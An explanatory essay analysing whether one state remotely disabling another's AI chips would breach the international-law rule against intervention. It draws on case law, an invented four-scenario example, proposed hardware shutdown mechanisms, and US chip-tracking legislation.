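# Whether remotely shutting down another state's AI computing is unlawful intervention in its internal affairs

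## The rule against intervention and the case of a remote shutdown

Under international law, the principle of non-intervention forbids a state from coercing another on matters that the other is entitled to decide for itself. It allows most of the influence that governments routinely exert on one another through diplomacy, trade, aid and public criticism. States and courts have no agreed definition of coercion.

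Most of the older disputes over the rule against intervention concerned warships, unpaid debts and support for rebels. Governments have now begun to run public services on AI systems, which depend on accelerators (specialised chips that train and operate AI models), and most countries buy their accelerators abroad. If the supplier's home government could switch the chips off remotely, would doing so be an unlawful intervention in the affairs of the country that depends on them? The question concerns shutdowns that a state orders in peacetime. Other rules largely govern companies acting on their own account and enemies at war.

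### Where the rule comes from

The rule against intervention between states comes mainly from customary international law, the unwritten law that forms when states generally act in a certain way and believe that the law requires or permits them to do so. The United Nations Charter does not spell out a general duty of states to stay out of each other's affairs, as the International Court of Justice (1986) acknowledged in *Nicaragua v. United States*. The standard wording of the rule still comes from that judgment.

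Non-intervention first entered treaty law in the Americas. Budzianowska (2025), in *The Development of the Principle of Non-Intervention in International Jurisprudence*, traces the principle from the Drago Doctrine of 1902, which rejected the use of armed force to collect debts, to the Montevideo Convention of 1933 and the Charter of the Organization of American States in 1948. Latin American governments pressed for these texts largely in reaction to United States interventions in the Caribbean and Central America. The amended Charter (Organization of American States, 1997) contains two separate prohibitions. Article 19 bans intervention in another state's internal or external affairs for any reason, whether by armed force or other interference. Article 20 is narrower but more relevant to a dispute over technology. It bars economic or political coercion that aims "to force the sovereign will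 of another State" and to gain advantages from it. These treaty duties apply only between members of the organisation.

For the rest of the world, the central text is the UN General Assembly's *Declaration on Principles of International Law concerning Friendly Relations and Co-operation* (1970), or Friendly Relations Declaration. General Assembly resolutions do not ordinarily bind states, but this one has unusual weight because states adopted it by consensus and meant it to restate existing law. Its passage on intervention denies every state the right to intervene, "for any reason whatever", in the affairs of another. It condemns armed intervention and any other interference or attempted threat against a state's "political, economic and cultural elements". A state whose chips had been disabled would quote the next sentence, which forbids a state to coerce another, by "economic, political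 or any other type of measures", in order to obtain "the subordination of the exercise of its sovereign rights" and to secure advantages. The Declaration also forbids financing or inciting armed activities meant to overthrow another government, and it affirms each state's right to choose its own political, economic, social and cultural systems. A later passage, on co-operation, extends non-intervention to relations in the "technical and trade fields".

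Taken literally, this prohibition would cover even a tariff that a government imposes to win a concession, because the tariff is an economic measure and the concession is an advantage. Seppänen and Smith, in *The New Chinese Doctrine of Non-Intervention*, recall the scholar Tom Farer's remark that prohibitions of this kind, read literally, would outlaw diplomacy. Whether a measure is unlawful therefore depends on the conditions that narrow the rule, which lawyers look for in the Nicaragua judgment.

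### Nicaragua v. United States

The case arose from Nicaragua's 1979 revolution, in which the Sandinistas overthrew President Anastasio Somoza. The United States at first gave the new government economic aid. It ended that aid in April 1981, citing reports that Nicaragua was helping to arm guerrillas in El Salvador, and went on to support the contras, armed opponents of the Sandinistas who operated along the borders with Honduras and Costa Rica. By 1983 Congress was voting funds for them. The United States was also responsible for the mining of Nicaraguan ports in early 1984 and a series of attacks on ports, oil installations and a naval base. It cut Nicaragua's sugar quota by 90 per cent and, in May 1985, declared a trade embargo. Nicaragua had brought its case in April 1984. The United States contested the Court's jurisdiction, lost, and took no further part, so the Court ruled in June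 1986 without American pleadings on the merits.

The United States had accepted the jurisdiction of the International Court of Justice with a reservation about multilateral treaties, which kept the UN Charter and the OAS Charter out of the case. The Court therefore had to establish the rule against intervention in customary law, which is why its judgment is an authority on custom. The Court relied on the Friendly Relations Declaration, inter-American instruments and the Helsinki Final Act of 1975 as evidence that states accept non-intervention as law. It also noted that the United States had called an earlier resolution against intervention "only a statement of political intention and not a formulation of law" when voting for it in 1965, but made no such statement in 1970, when the Declaration repeated the essentials of that resolution.

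State practice was harder to establish, because states often interfere with one another. The Court held that a customary rule does not need perfect obedience. It is enough that states generally comply, treat departures as breaches, and plead an exception when accused instead of denying the rule. United States officials gave political reasons for opposing the Sandinistas, but the country's legal defence relied on an exception, collective self-defence, which is the right to help a state that has suffered an armed attack. The United States never claimed a general legal right to back an opposition whose cause it favoured. By the same reasoning, a state that shut down foreign computers and defended itself by pleading an exception would confirm the rule, even if it had also broken it.

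The International Court of Justice found, by twelve votes to three, that the United States had unlawfully intervened in Nicaragua by training, arming, equipping, financing and supplying the contras. It rejected the US plea of self-defence by the same margin. The Court considered it enough that the United States intended to coerce Nicaragua on matters Nicaragua was free to decide, and that the contras intended to overthrow the government, so it did not need to decide whether the United States shared that aim. Aid to the contras could have been lawful if it had been strictly humanitarian and available to everyone in need in Nicaragua. The Court did not regard the US cut in aid to Nicaragua, the sugar quota or the embargo as breaches of the customary rule against intervention.

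### Reserved domain and coercion

Nearly every later discussion starts from the test in paragraph 205 of the judgment. The test has two elements, and an act is unlawful intervention only if it satisfies both.

First, the intervention must concern a matter that state sovereignty leaves each state "to decide freely". Lawyers call these matters the reserved domain, or *domaine réservé*. The International Court of Justice named a state's choice of political, economic, social and cultural system, and its foreign policy. These examples are broad, and the Court did not present them as a complete list. International law now covers almost every subject, but a matter can still belong to the reserved domain if the law leaves the state some real discretion over it. That discretion shrinks or disappears where a treaty or a customary duty has already settled what the state must do.

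The second element is coercion. The Court held that intervention is wrongful if a state uses "methods of coercion" against choices that "must remain free ones". It called coercion the very essence of prohibited intervention but did not define it. It said coercion is particularly obvious when a state uses force, either directly or through support for armed groups abroad, and it addressed only the aspects of the rule relevant to the dispute. Budzianowska considers the lack of a definition a serious omission for cyber operations and other less visible forms of pressure. That seems right, because the judgment gives firm guidance only on cases similar to its own, which involved mines and guerrillas, and disabling a data centre has little in common with those.

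Still, the two elements together exclude a lot of conduct. A minister who urges another country not to buy a certain firm's chips is meddling in a matter that country may decide for itself, but persuasion is not coercion. A government that applies severe pressure to stop a genocide may well be coercing the state responsible, but no state is free to decide whether to commit genocide. According to Seppänen and Smith, China frequently describes foreign criticism of its policies as gross interference in its internal affairs and a serious contravention of international law. Under the Court's test, criticism alone would not be unlawful intervention. Some states and scholars would loosen or drop the coercion requirement, but the test in paragraph 205 remains the usual starting point.

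### Force, sovereignty and lawful retaliation

An act that breaks the rule against intervention can also break two closely related rules. One is the ban on the threat or use of force, found in Article 2(4) of the UN Charter and in customary international law. The other is the duty to respect territorial sovereignty, a state's exclusive authority over its own land, waters and airspace.

Unlike unlawful intervention, a violation of sovereignty requires no pressure on anyone's decisions. The Corfu Channel case of 1949 is an example. After two British warships struck mines in Albanian waters, the Royal Navy swept the strait without Albania's consent, saying it was securing evidence for a future court case. As Budzianowska recounts, the Court held that the operation violated Albanian sovereignty, although Britain disclaimed any hostile purpose. The breach did not depend on any demand that Albania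 change a policy. The Court also rejected Britain's claim to a right of intervention, partly because such a right "would be reserved for the most powerful States". That concern applies to AI hardware too, because only a few governments could ever be in a position to switch off another's chips.

The findings in Nicaragua show how far the three rules overlap and where they come apart.

| Act of the United States | Use of force | Intervention | Breach of sovereignty |
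|---|---|---|---|
| Mining Nicaraguan waters | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Arming and training the contras | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Funding the contras, taken alone | No | Yes | No separate ruling |
| Flying over Nicaragua without permission | No such finding | No such finding | Yes |

The International Court of Justice held that the mere supply of money to the contras was "undoubtedly an act of intervention" but not in itself a use of force. A state can therefore coerce another, and so intervene unlawfully, without using force or sending anyone across a border.

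A remote shutdown does not fit easily under the rules on force or sovereignty. Every act that the Court classed as force in 1986 involved weapons or fighters. A disabling command involves neither, although its effects in a hospital could be grave. Sovereignty seems a better fit, since the command stops machines on another state's soil without that state's consent, but governments disagree about whether remote acts can breach sovereignty as such. According to Lawfare, the United Kingdom declined in official statements in 2018, 2021 and 2022 to accept that international law yet contains a separate rule against such breaches, and relies instead on a broad principle of non-intervention. A government that takes this view must rely mainly on non-intervention to challenge hostile acts below the level of force, while other states may also be able to claim a breach of sovereignty.

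The International Law Commission (2001), the UN body that drafts statements of international law, uses the term retorsion for unfriendly conduct that breaks none of the acting state's obligations, such as withdrawing voluntary aid. A countermeasure is an otherwise unlawful act that the law excuses, under strict conditions, as a response to another state's earlier breach. The difference depends on whether the act breaches a duty owed to the target state, so a government could not make a shutdown lawful merely by calling it retorsion. In Nicaragua, the United States failed on another point, because even if Nicaragua had wronged its neighbours, only those neighbours could have taken proportionate countermeasures, not a third state acting on their behalf.

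### An invented case in four versions

The following case is invented. Off-switches built into chips are still largely a design idea. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), a survey of ways to enforce rules through AI hardware, rates them as needing further research and development, and as politically speculative because of sovereignty concerns.

Suppose State B runs three public systems on 50,000 accelerators. One assesses taxes, another sorts hospital patients by urgency, and the third is a national language model. A firm in State A supplied 45,000 of the chips. Each of these can be disabled remotely by a command with a valid cryptographic signature, and A's government can order the firm to send that command. The other 5,000 chips come from other makers and would keep working. If all the chips are equally powerful, B would be left with a tenth of its computing capacity and would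 have to choose which services to keep running. The example uses systems that belong to B's government because the rule against intervention protects states. A shutdown aimed at a private company would engage the rule only if A were using the company to put pressure on B.

In the *threatened shutdown*, A says it will disable the 45,000 chips unless B drops a rival supplier. This comes close to the wording of the Friendly Relations Declaration, which refers to measures that subordinate another state's exercise of its sovereign rights. But it is unclear whether choosing a chip supplier is a sovereign right in the relevant sense. States bargain hard over each other's purchases, and B might give in because the threat leaves it no real choice or because the rival's chips are not worth a quarrel.

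In the *silent shutdown*, A sends the command without making a demand or saying anything before or after. B's engineers may spend the first hours looking for a fault, while tax assessment stops and nurses go back to sorting patients by hand. The damage could be the same as A would have inflicted if B had refused the demand about its supplier. Yet the Declaration refers to coercing a state *in order to obtain* something from it, and A has asked for nothing. Paragraph 205 of the Nicaragua judgment contains no such phrase and leaves open whether a state can coerce another without telling it what to do.

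B is less obviously the innocent party in the *treaty shutdown*. It agreed in a treaty with A to limit the computing power it uses to train a model, and it has exceeded that limit. A disables the chips in response. B can hardly claim that the size of the training run was a matter for B alone. It could still argue that the treaty covered training and had nothing to do with taxes or hospitals, or that a promise to respect a limit does not permit A to enforce it by remote command. A might argue that its act was a countermeasure, which would raise the question of whether it had met the conditions for one.

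Finally, in the *sales stop*, A forbids its firm to sell B any new chips but sends no command, so all 50,000 accelerators keep running until they wear out or become obsolete. This looks like an ordinary export control, a national law that restricts what may be supplied to foreign buyers, and it may be no more than retorsion if A never promised to keep selling. But B made its tax office and hospitals dependent on one foreign supplier, and it may not be able to replace nine-tenths of its chips before the old ones fail.

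## How AI hardware can be disabled from abroad, and how much of this exists

In the hypothetical case, State A could order a firm to switch off 45,000 of State B's chips. No government has publicly shown that it can do this to the AI chips now in use, though several existing or proposed technologies would provide part of that ability. A supplier could send chips a command that disables them, refuse to renew an authorisation they need, or make them work only in approved locations. It could also withhold updates, or cut off customers who rent computing power or use an AI model over the internet.

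A company usually operates the control, and its home government acts by giving the company orders. *AI Kill Switches* (Feldgoise, Chavez and Ji, 2026), an explainer from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), calls whoever has technical control of a kill switch the "intervention owner", who may be neither the developer nor the owner of the technology. The explainer covers emergencies in which an AI system causes harm, and some of the policy proposals it discusses would let officials order a shutdown. A government could use the same controls against another government's systems.

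| Route | Who holds the control | What the target loses | How fast | Reversible? | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signed disabling command | Holder of the signing key, probably the chip's designer | Use of every chip that receives the command | Almost at once, if the chips are online | Yes, unless the command destroys circuitry | Proposed |
| Periodic authorisation | Issuer of the licences | All or nearly all of the chip's performance | When the current licence runs out | Yes, with a new licence | Proposed; a commercial product uses a similar principle |
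| Location lock | Operator of the location servers and whoever sets the permitted regions | Use of chips that fail the check | At the next failed check | Yes, once the chip passes | Location checks deployed; locking proposed |
| Withheld firmware and updates | Chip maker | Security fixes, repairs to faulty software, new features | Months or years | Mostly | Possible with existing products |
| Cloud or model cut-off | Cloud or AI company | Rented computing or access to a model | Minutes to hours | Yes | Deployed |

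### Commands, licences and locks

A signed disabling command would rely on public-key cryptography. The designer signs the command with a secret key and builds a matching public key into each chip, which lets the chip check the signature and reject forged commands. B's engineers could take a chip apart and read the public key, but they would still need the secret key to sign a command. They could, however, disconnect the data centre from outside networks before the command arrived, if they had warning and the services could run without those connections.

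Some of the technology needed to disable AI hardware from abroad already exists. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, Nvidia's H100 accelerator contains keys fused in at manufacture, checks the signature on its firmware (the basic software inside a device) at start-up, and can prove its state to another computer. Nvidia built these features for security in shared data centres, and they do not themselves shut the chip down. In principle, though, a manufacturer could sign a firmware update that slowed or stopped the chip, and an operator might install it without knowing what it did.

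With periodic authorisation, a chip works only while someone keeps renewing its licence, so disconnecting the data centre gives no protection. The most detailed design, by the researcher James Petrie, would scatter thousands of small security blocks across a chip. Each block guards a piece of essential circuitry and counts down a usage allowance. To renew the allowance, the block generates a random number, the licence issuer signs it, and the block checks the signature. The number changes each time, so the operator cannot reuse an old licence. If the allowance runs out, the block introduces faults that make the chip useless.

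The blocks would take up little space. Each needs about 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 of them would use 400 million, or 0.5% of the 80 billion on an H100. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* still treats this budget as tight, because the blocks would also need protection against attackers who try to defeat the licence check by measuring a chip's power use or disturbing its voltage.

Under Offline Licensing, a less drastic scheme from the research organisation RAND, a chip falls back to 1 per cent of its performance when its licence expires. State B's 45,000 chips would then do the work of 450. With the 5,000 from other makers, B would have the equivalent of 5,450 chips, or about 11 per cent of what it had before. Intel already sells a product, Intel On Demand, that uses a similar method to unlock processor features for paying customers. On hardware of this kind, letting a licence lapse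 (an omission) stops the machine just as sending a disabling command (an act) does.

Location locking adds the condition that the chip be in a permitted region. A trusted server sends the chip a cryptographic challenge and times the reply. Light travels about 300 kilometres in a millisecond, so if the reply arrives within two milliseconds of the challenge, the chip is at most 300 kilometres away. A slow network can make a chip seem farther away than it is, but never nearer. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* draws on work by Brass and Aarne, who estimated that several dozen such servers could check locations for less than a million dollars over several years. They also described "region locking", which would disable a chip whose location the servers could not verify. A government that controlled the servers or the list of permitted regions could therefore disable chips that had never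 moved.

The checking half of this system is now in commercial use. On 30 November 2026 Nvidia announced that neoclouds, cloud companies that specialise in renting out AI chips, must run its Fleet Intelligence software if they are outside the United States. Martin's *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (2026) reports that Nvidia presented the requirement as a measure against smuggling. EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026) reports that the software covers more than 100,000 of Nvidia's chips and estimates their location from server data and communication delays. Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) cites CSET's estimate that such checks are accurate to about 20 miles at best. That is usually enough to identify a country, but not to tell Singapore from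 the nearest parts of Malaysia.

### Withheld updates and cloud cut-offs

A supplier can also do harm by withholding updates. Accelerators need drivers, firmware and security fixes, and if a chip accepts only firmware signed by its maker, its owner cannot write a replacement. If A stopped all updates, B's 45,000 chips would keep running at first, but losses would build up as new AI software stopped supporting the old drivers and attackers found flaws that nobody fixed. Resuming updates would solve most of these problems but would not undo break-ins that had already happened.

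Governments have begun to regulate this kind of support for the machines that make chips. The MATCH Act, a bill before the US Congress, would restrict sales and servicing of equipment from the Dutch firm ASML and Japan's Tokyo Electron. Faisal (2026) reports in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* that negotiators softened the servicing rules, so that companies would need US permission to service restricted tools in China rather than face an outright ban. A similar rule for accelerators would require no new technology.

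Cutting off a cloud customer is easier still. The provider can suspend the account or reduce its share of chips. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* classes this as deployable now because providers already do it routinely. An AI company can also block a customer's access to a model, and a US order of June 2026 cut off access to two of Anthropic's models. A government that runs its AI on its own premises cannot be cut off by a cloud provider, and one that rents computing may be able to move to a provider elsewhere.

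Moving elsewhere has become harder for Chinese firms. In November 2026 the US Commerce Department issued a rule on remote access to advanced chips that reaches data centres outside the United States. Faisal (2026) reports in *Nvidia Now Demands Customer Lists From Neoclouds Before Handing Over GPUs* that an overseas data centre needs a US licence to supply Chinese-headquartered companies with more than a set amount of processing performance. Data centres already over the limit have until 17 February 2027. The rule restricts whom a chip's owner may serve, so a customer may lose its computing even though the rule does not disable any chips.

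### From the proposals of 2024 to the survey of 2026

Much of the work on remote disabling began as an attempt to enforce export controls after chips had been sold. In 2024, RAND researchers and others asked how far existing chip features could support licensing, and Brass and Aarne worked out how to verify a chip's location. That year, Sastry and colleagues also discussed how expiring licences could "digitise" export controls, in a widely cited paper on computing power and AI governance, but they called remote enforcement through hardware "highly speculative".

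The 2025 proposals, which include Petrie's off-switch and FlexHEG, worked out more of the engineering. FlexHEG, a design by Petrie and colleagues, encloses the AI chip together with a second processor that checks compliance. If someone broke into the enclosure, the device could erase its secrets or permanently disable the chip by blowing tiny fuses. FlexHEG's designers were confident that some version was feasible but expected early ones to compromise on security. They also proposed requiring all or most of a group of governments to approve certain operations, so that no single country could block them.

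*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, published in April 2026, rated twenty mechanisms from this literature on a four-step scale: currently deployable, near-term, requires research and development, and speculative. On technical grounds, remote disablement falls in the third category, which covers plausible ideas that lack a working prototype. Its political rating is lower because of the sovereignty objection that the power to disable chips remotely would give its holder a "single point of geopolitical leverage" that many states would refuse to accept. At present that holder would most likely be the United States.

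The survey draws a comparison with the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear facilities with the consent of member states and has no power to shut them down remotely. Dividing authority over an off-switch among several governments might answer the objection, but nobody has yet produced a detailed design. The objection is a political judgement about what states would accept. It does not show that remote disabling would be unlawful, but it suggests that importing governments would see an off-switch as a threat to their independence even before anyone used it.

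There are also technical objections, since the target would have the chips in its own buildings. A state with an advanced laboratory could cut into a chip and rewire it. Doing this thousands of times would be too expensive, so B might restore some chips for its hospitals but not all 45,000. A more serious weakness is that a rival state could tamper with the design or production of a whole batch.

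Time is the other constraint. According to a 2024 estimate that the survey adopts, development would take 18 months to four years, and widespread deployment another four years. Work that began in April 2026 would reach widespread use between late 2031 and 2034. By then importing states may have other suppliers, and China is investing heavily to become one. Special circuitry can't be added to chips already in service, so firmware is the likelier way to disable them remotely.

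### China's questions to Nvidia

On 31 July 2025 the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, summoned Nvidia over alleged backdoors in its H20 chip. A backdoor is a hidden way into a device that bypasses the owner's controls. Nvidia had designed the H20 for the Chinese market to comply with US export controls, and the US government had just agreed to let sales resume after blocking them in April. The regulator cited calls by US lawmakers for tracking in exported chips, and claimed that American AI experts had described Nvidia's tracking and remote-shutdown technology as mature. It told Nvidia to explain the risk and hand over supporting documents, but its public notice gave no technical evidence.

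Nvidia replied that its chips had no backdoors through which anyone could gain remote access or control. A few days later its chief security officer, David Reber, published a blog post titled *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware.* Reber argued that a built-in off-switch would be a permanent flaw that hackers and hostile governments could exploit. He cited the Clipper chip, a US encryption device of the 1990s that gave officials a way to read protected communications. Researchers found serious weaknesses in it. Reber accepted optional software that the customer controls, such as a feature that lets owners wipe a lost phone, but rejected a switch that someone else controls.

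Nvidia's denial fits the evidence better than the allegation. Eight months later, the survey still listed hardware off-switches among the mechanisms without a prototype. But a foreign buyer cannot easily confirm that a complex chip contains no hidden function, and the maker's control over signed firmware gives the buyer some reason to worry even if the chip has none. The Chinese regulator also had grounds for concern about American policy, because a bill then before the Senate would have required a study of ways to alter chips after sale.

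### The Chip Security Act

Senator Tom Cotton introduced that bill, the *Chip Security Act*, in the U.S. Senate in May 2025. It mainly targets smuggling. The United States has restricted exports of its most advanced AI chips to China since 2022, but according to one estimate cited in Tavenner's *Should We Track AI Chips?* (2026), smugglers took more than 450,000 of them there in 2024 and 2025.

Cotton's bill would give the Secretary of Commerce 180 days to require location verification on advanced chips before export. Companies with export licences would have to report credible information that a chip had moved, reached a different user or been tampered with. The bill does not mention kill switches, but it would require the Secretary to study further mechanisms within a year, including "methods to modify the functionality" of illicitly acquired chips, which would cover disabling them. The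 study could also serve "any national security or foreign policy objective" that the Secretary thought appropriate, and the Secretary would have to impose any mechanism judged suitable within two more years. A government in State B's position would notice that the foreign policy purpose extends well beyond catching smugglers.

The U.S. House of Representatives' *Chip Security Act* (2025) originally set the same deadline. In June 2026 its sponsor, Bill Huizenga, offered a much-changed text as an addition to the annual defence bill. This text, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026), would give the Secretary a year to require some mechanism that can reliably show whether a chip has gone illegally to a "destination of concern", which means a country under a US arms embargo or any other country the Secretary names. Options include location checks by timed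 signals, periodic on-site audits, and assurances from a trusted company that keeps the chips under its control. The requirements could differ by region and by customer.

Nothing in Huizenga's text may "be construed to direct the Secretary" to require mechanisms that could hinder a chip's functionality, such as a kill switch or geofencing, which restricts a device to a set area. The text also would not direct the Secretary to require location checks that need physical changes to hardware. It omits the study of modifying illicitly acquired chips and the open-ended foreign policy purpose. Later enhancements would be optional for the Secretary.

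Under this wording, the Act would not oblige the Secretary to require kill switches, but it would not forbid the Secretary to seek them under another law, and a separate clause preserves existing enforcement powers. Manufacturers would also remain free to build them voluntarily. Still, the House text would give little support to a Secretary who wanted every exported chip to be remotely disablable, while Cotton's original could give rather more.

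Industry groups opposed even the tracking. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible." Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) reports that Representative Bill Foster, a co-sponsor, later said Nvidia's representatives had privately told him the company could do the tracking. Foster had nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not comment. Nvidia's later decision to require Fleet Intelligence makes his account more believable, at least for location checks. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *Congress' Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities* also warns that built-in location verification could create new vulnerabilities for attackers to exploit.

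The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill by voice vote on 26 March 2026, a week after prosecutors charged a co-founder of the server maker Super Micro with diverting Nvidia processors to China, according to Bloomberg Law's *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case* (2026). *Tech* (2026), from the Office of Senator Jim Banks, noted that by July the bill was also set to be included in the Senate's defence bill. Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, gave the last approval on 3 December.

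On 9 December the Act was in the House's final version of the defence bill, which Congress was on course to pass within days, according to The Business Times' *New export controls put on fast track after Jensen Huang hearing* (2026). Faisal says the Act requires either location tracking or inventory monitoring, which is closer to Huizenga's range of options than to Cotton's single requirement. In that form, it would let the US government find out where chips are but not disable them.

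### The features that matter for the legal test

For the law on intervention, it matters how precisely A can aim a shutdown, whether A can undo it, whether B can tell what has happened, and whether equipment B already has stops working. How the command is encrypted matters little.

How precisely A targets a shutdown could reveal its purpose. Feldgoise and colleagues note that an operator can disconnect a single chip or an entire data centre. But disabling a chip stops every job running on it. If B's accelerators sort hospital patients by day and train a language model at night, A cannot stop the training without also interrupting the hospitals. A cloud company can be more selective, because it can close one ministry's account and leave the rest open. If A could have spared the hospitals and chose not to, B has a stronger argument that the harm to them was part of the pressure.

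A shutdown that A can lift is useful for bargaining, since A can offer to restore the chips in return for a concession. It is also easier to defend as a countermeasure, because the International Law Commission's rules require A, as far as possible, to choose a measure that lets it resume performing its obligations. A shutdown that ends when A renews a licence would meet that condition far more easily than one that blows a fuse. Restoring the chips would not, however, undo harm to a patient whom the hospital treated too late.

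Slowing a chip down is the easiest kind of shutdown to keep secret. B's engineers may blame overheating or bad software for weeks, whereas they would notice a closed cloud account at once, even if the government order behind it stayed secret. A hidden shutdown is also harder to attribute. A criminal who stole the signing key could send the same command as A's government, and B would have to show that a state was behind it before accusing A of intervention.

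The methods differ most in how they affect equipment that B already owns. Disabling commands, expired licences and location locks stop it from working, but none of these is yet in use against another state's AI chips. Withholding updates leaves the equipment running for a time. A cloud cut-off ends a service to a customer who never owned the machines, and export controls prevent new purchases.

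## Whether technology policy is a matter each state may decide freely

In the threatened shutdown, A will disable 45,000 of B's chips unless B drops a rival supplier. B can call this unlawful intervention only if the choice of supplier belongs to its reserved domain. The silent shutdown is harder to assess, because A demands nothing and B must work out which of its decisions the shutdown affects. No international court has ruled on AI policy, so the answer must come from how courts and governments have treated other subjects.

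### The 1923 opinion on nationality

The leading early source on the reserved domain is the Permanent Court of International Justice's *Advisory Opinion No. 4* (1923), usually called the Nationality Decrees opinion. In November 1921 the authorities in Tunisia and the French zone of Morocco issued decrees that made some British subjects living there French nationals. Britain objected and, when France refused arbitration, took the dispute to the Council of the League of Nations. France relied on a clause in the League's Covenant that barred the Council from recommending a settlement if the dispute arose from a matter "solely within the domestic jurisdiction" of one party. The Council asked the Court whether this was such a dispute.

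The Court replied that the extent of a state's exclusive jurisdiction is "an essentially relative question" that depends on how international relations develop. In 1923, international law in principle let each state decide questions of nationality. But a state's promises to other states may limit its discretion, and Britain said that France had made such promises. According to Melbourne Law School's *Advisory Opinion No. 4 (Nationality Decrees issued in Tunis and Morocco)*, a summary of the case, one British argument relied on an 1897 Anglo-French agreement with a most-favoured-nation clause, which entitles a state to terms as good as any other state gets. An 1896 treaty let Italians in Tunisia keep their nationality, so Britain claimed the same right for its own subjects. France answered that the clause covered only economic matters.

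The Court found that the matter was not solely French, because Britain's arguments were serious and the dispute depended on what the treaties meant. Merely citing a treaty would not have been enough. The Court did not decide which side was right. It added that the domestic-jurisdiction clause ceases to apply only in relation to states entitled to invoke the obligation, so whether a decision is B's own business can depend on which state is objecting. If B has promised A that it will limit a training run, a third state that also dislikes the project cannot invoke that promise.

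The 1923 opinion concerned the powers of an international organisation, so it does not directly cover pressure by one state on another. The International Court of Justice addressed such pressure in the Nicaragua judgment, where it gave a state's "political, economic, social and cultural system" and its foreign policy as examples of matters each state may decide freely. Later in the judgment it said that domestic policy falls within a state's exclusive jurisdiction, provided that the policy violates no obligation of international law.

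### Unregulated subjects or remaining discretion

Lawyers have read these authorities in two ways. On the narrower reading, the reserved domain contains only subjects that international law does not regulate at all. The encyclopedia entry *Domaine Réservé* (Ziegler, 2013) begins with a definition of this kind, describing areas where states are "free from international obligations and regulation", but goes on to show that hardly any subject now fits it. In 1923 a government could plausibly say that how it treated its own population was nobody else's concern, but human rights law has since ended that. Even nationality is now partly an international matter. The UN Charter's drafters had already seen the problem in 1945, when they replaced the Covenant's "solely" with "essentially within the domestic jurisdiction" so that the equivalent clause would still cover something.

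AI policy would fail the narrower test because B's hospital system affects patients' rights under human rights treaties, its tax system handles personal data, and its chip imports fall under trade law. The examples in the Nicaragua judgment would also fail, because by 1986 trade agreements already governed much of most countries' economic policy, and the UN Charter governed much of their foreign policy. The Court can hardly have meant a test that excluded its own examples.

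The broader reading looks at the particular decision instead of the whole subject. If international law leaves a state more than one lawful option, the choice among those options belongs to the reserved domain, even if a treaty has ruled out others. Human rights law may forbid B to let its hospital software discriminate by race, but B can still decide whether to use software for this purpose at all. Marko Milanovic is an international lawyer and an editor of the coming third edition of the Tallinn Manual, an expert study of how international law applies to cyber operations. He considers any discretion within the bounds of international law to be enough.

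An opponent could point out that the Permanent Court of International Justice considered something close to the broader reading and did not adopt it. The Court accepted that "from one point of view" a state's jurisdiction is exclusive within whatever limits international law sets, but held that the phrase had a different meaning in the Covenant because of the Covenant's wording, above all the word "solely". The test in Nicaragua does not contain that word. It covers matters each state may "decide freely", which fits a decision within legal limits at least as well as a decision without any.

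Recent government statements on cyber operations also favour a wide reserved domain. Denmark describes it as matters that are "the sovereign prerogative of a State" and treats the examples in the Nicaragua judgment as an open list. Costa Rica adds that such choices fall within it whether public or private entities carry them out, which would cover a policy of leaving AI to private firms. Neither government mentions AI hardware, and the domain's boundary is still unsettled. In *The principle of non-intervention in international law* (2025), Mingashang proposed that the International Law Commission study the rule, partly because it is unclear exactly what terms such as "reserved domain" cover.

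The broader reading covers almost everything, even a ministry's choice of office printers. The reserved domain would then exclude few disputes, and unlawful intervention would differ from ordinary bargaining mainly in being coercive. That drawback seems acceptable, since the narrower reading would leave the rule with almost nothing to protect.

### Building and regulating AI

No general rule of international law requires a state to develop AI or forbids it from doing so, and the two leading AI powers both describe the decision as a matter of sovereignty. *Vice Foreign Minister Ma Zhaoxu Attends the United Nations High-level Meeting* (2025), from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, reports that Ma called for AI governance that upholds sovereign equality and ensures "the rights of all countries to develop AI". The ministry has also published China's Global AI Governance Initiative, which addresses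 suppliers more directly. It calls on states to respect other countries' sovereignty and obey their laws when providing them with AI products and services, and it opposes using AI to intervene in their internal affairs.

American officials use similar language for a different purpose. The United States' *Thematic Statement on Other Disarmament Measures and International Security* (2025), prepared for a committee of the UN General Assembly, opposes attempts to control AI through global bodies and says that AI governance "must respect national sovereignty". In *Remarks by Director Michael Kratsios at the India AI Impact Summit* (2026), the director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy made the same argument to governments that buy American technology. He rejected global governance of AI as a sacrifice of "national self-determination" and urged each country to acquire infrastructure,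 data, models and policies "within your borders, under your control", though he thought complete self-sufficiency unrealistic for any country.

The European Union has asserted its right to regulate technology in the face of US trade threats. In August 2025 President Trump threatened new tariffs on countries that had digital taxes or similar rules. He also threatened to restrict exports of "our Highly Protected Technology and Chips" unless those countries removed what he called discriminatory measures, according to his post as quoted in the Washington Examiner's *Trump threatens additional tariffs on countries imposing digital taxes*. Bloomberg Government's *EU Defends Digital Taxes After Trump Calls Them Unfair on US* (2025) notes that he did not single out any government. The European Commission's chief spokesperson, Paula Pinho, answered the next day that it was "the sovereign right of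 the EU and its member states" to regulate economic activity on their territory. The Commission had already refused in trade talks to make concessions on its digital laws, including the Artificial Intelligence Act, according to Liboreiro and Corlin (2025) in *EU defends sovereign right to regulate tech against Trump's latest tariff threat*.

The Commission was right about the subject under the discretion test, because a state may decide whether to regulate AI strictly, lightly or not at all, within the limits of its trade and human rights commitments. Trump's charge of discrimination would change that only if a trade commitment forbade the discrimination, and then only for the discriminatory part of the law. The customary rule protects states, so the member states would have a clearer claim under it than the Union.

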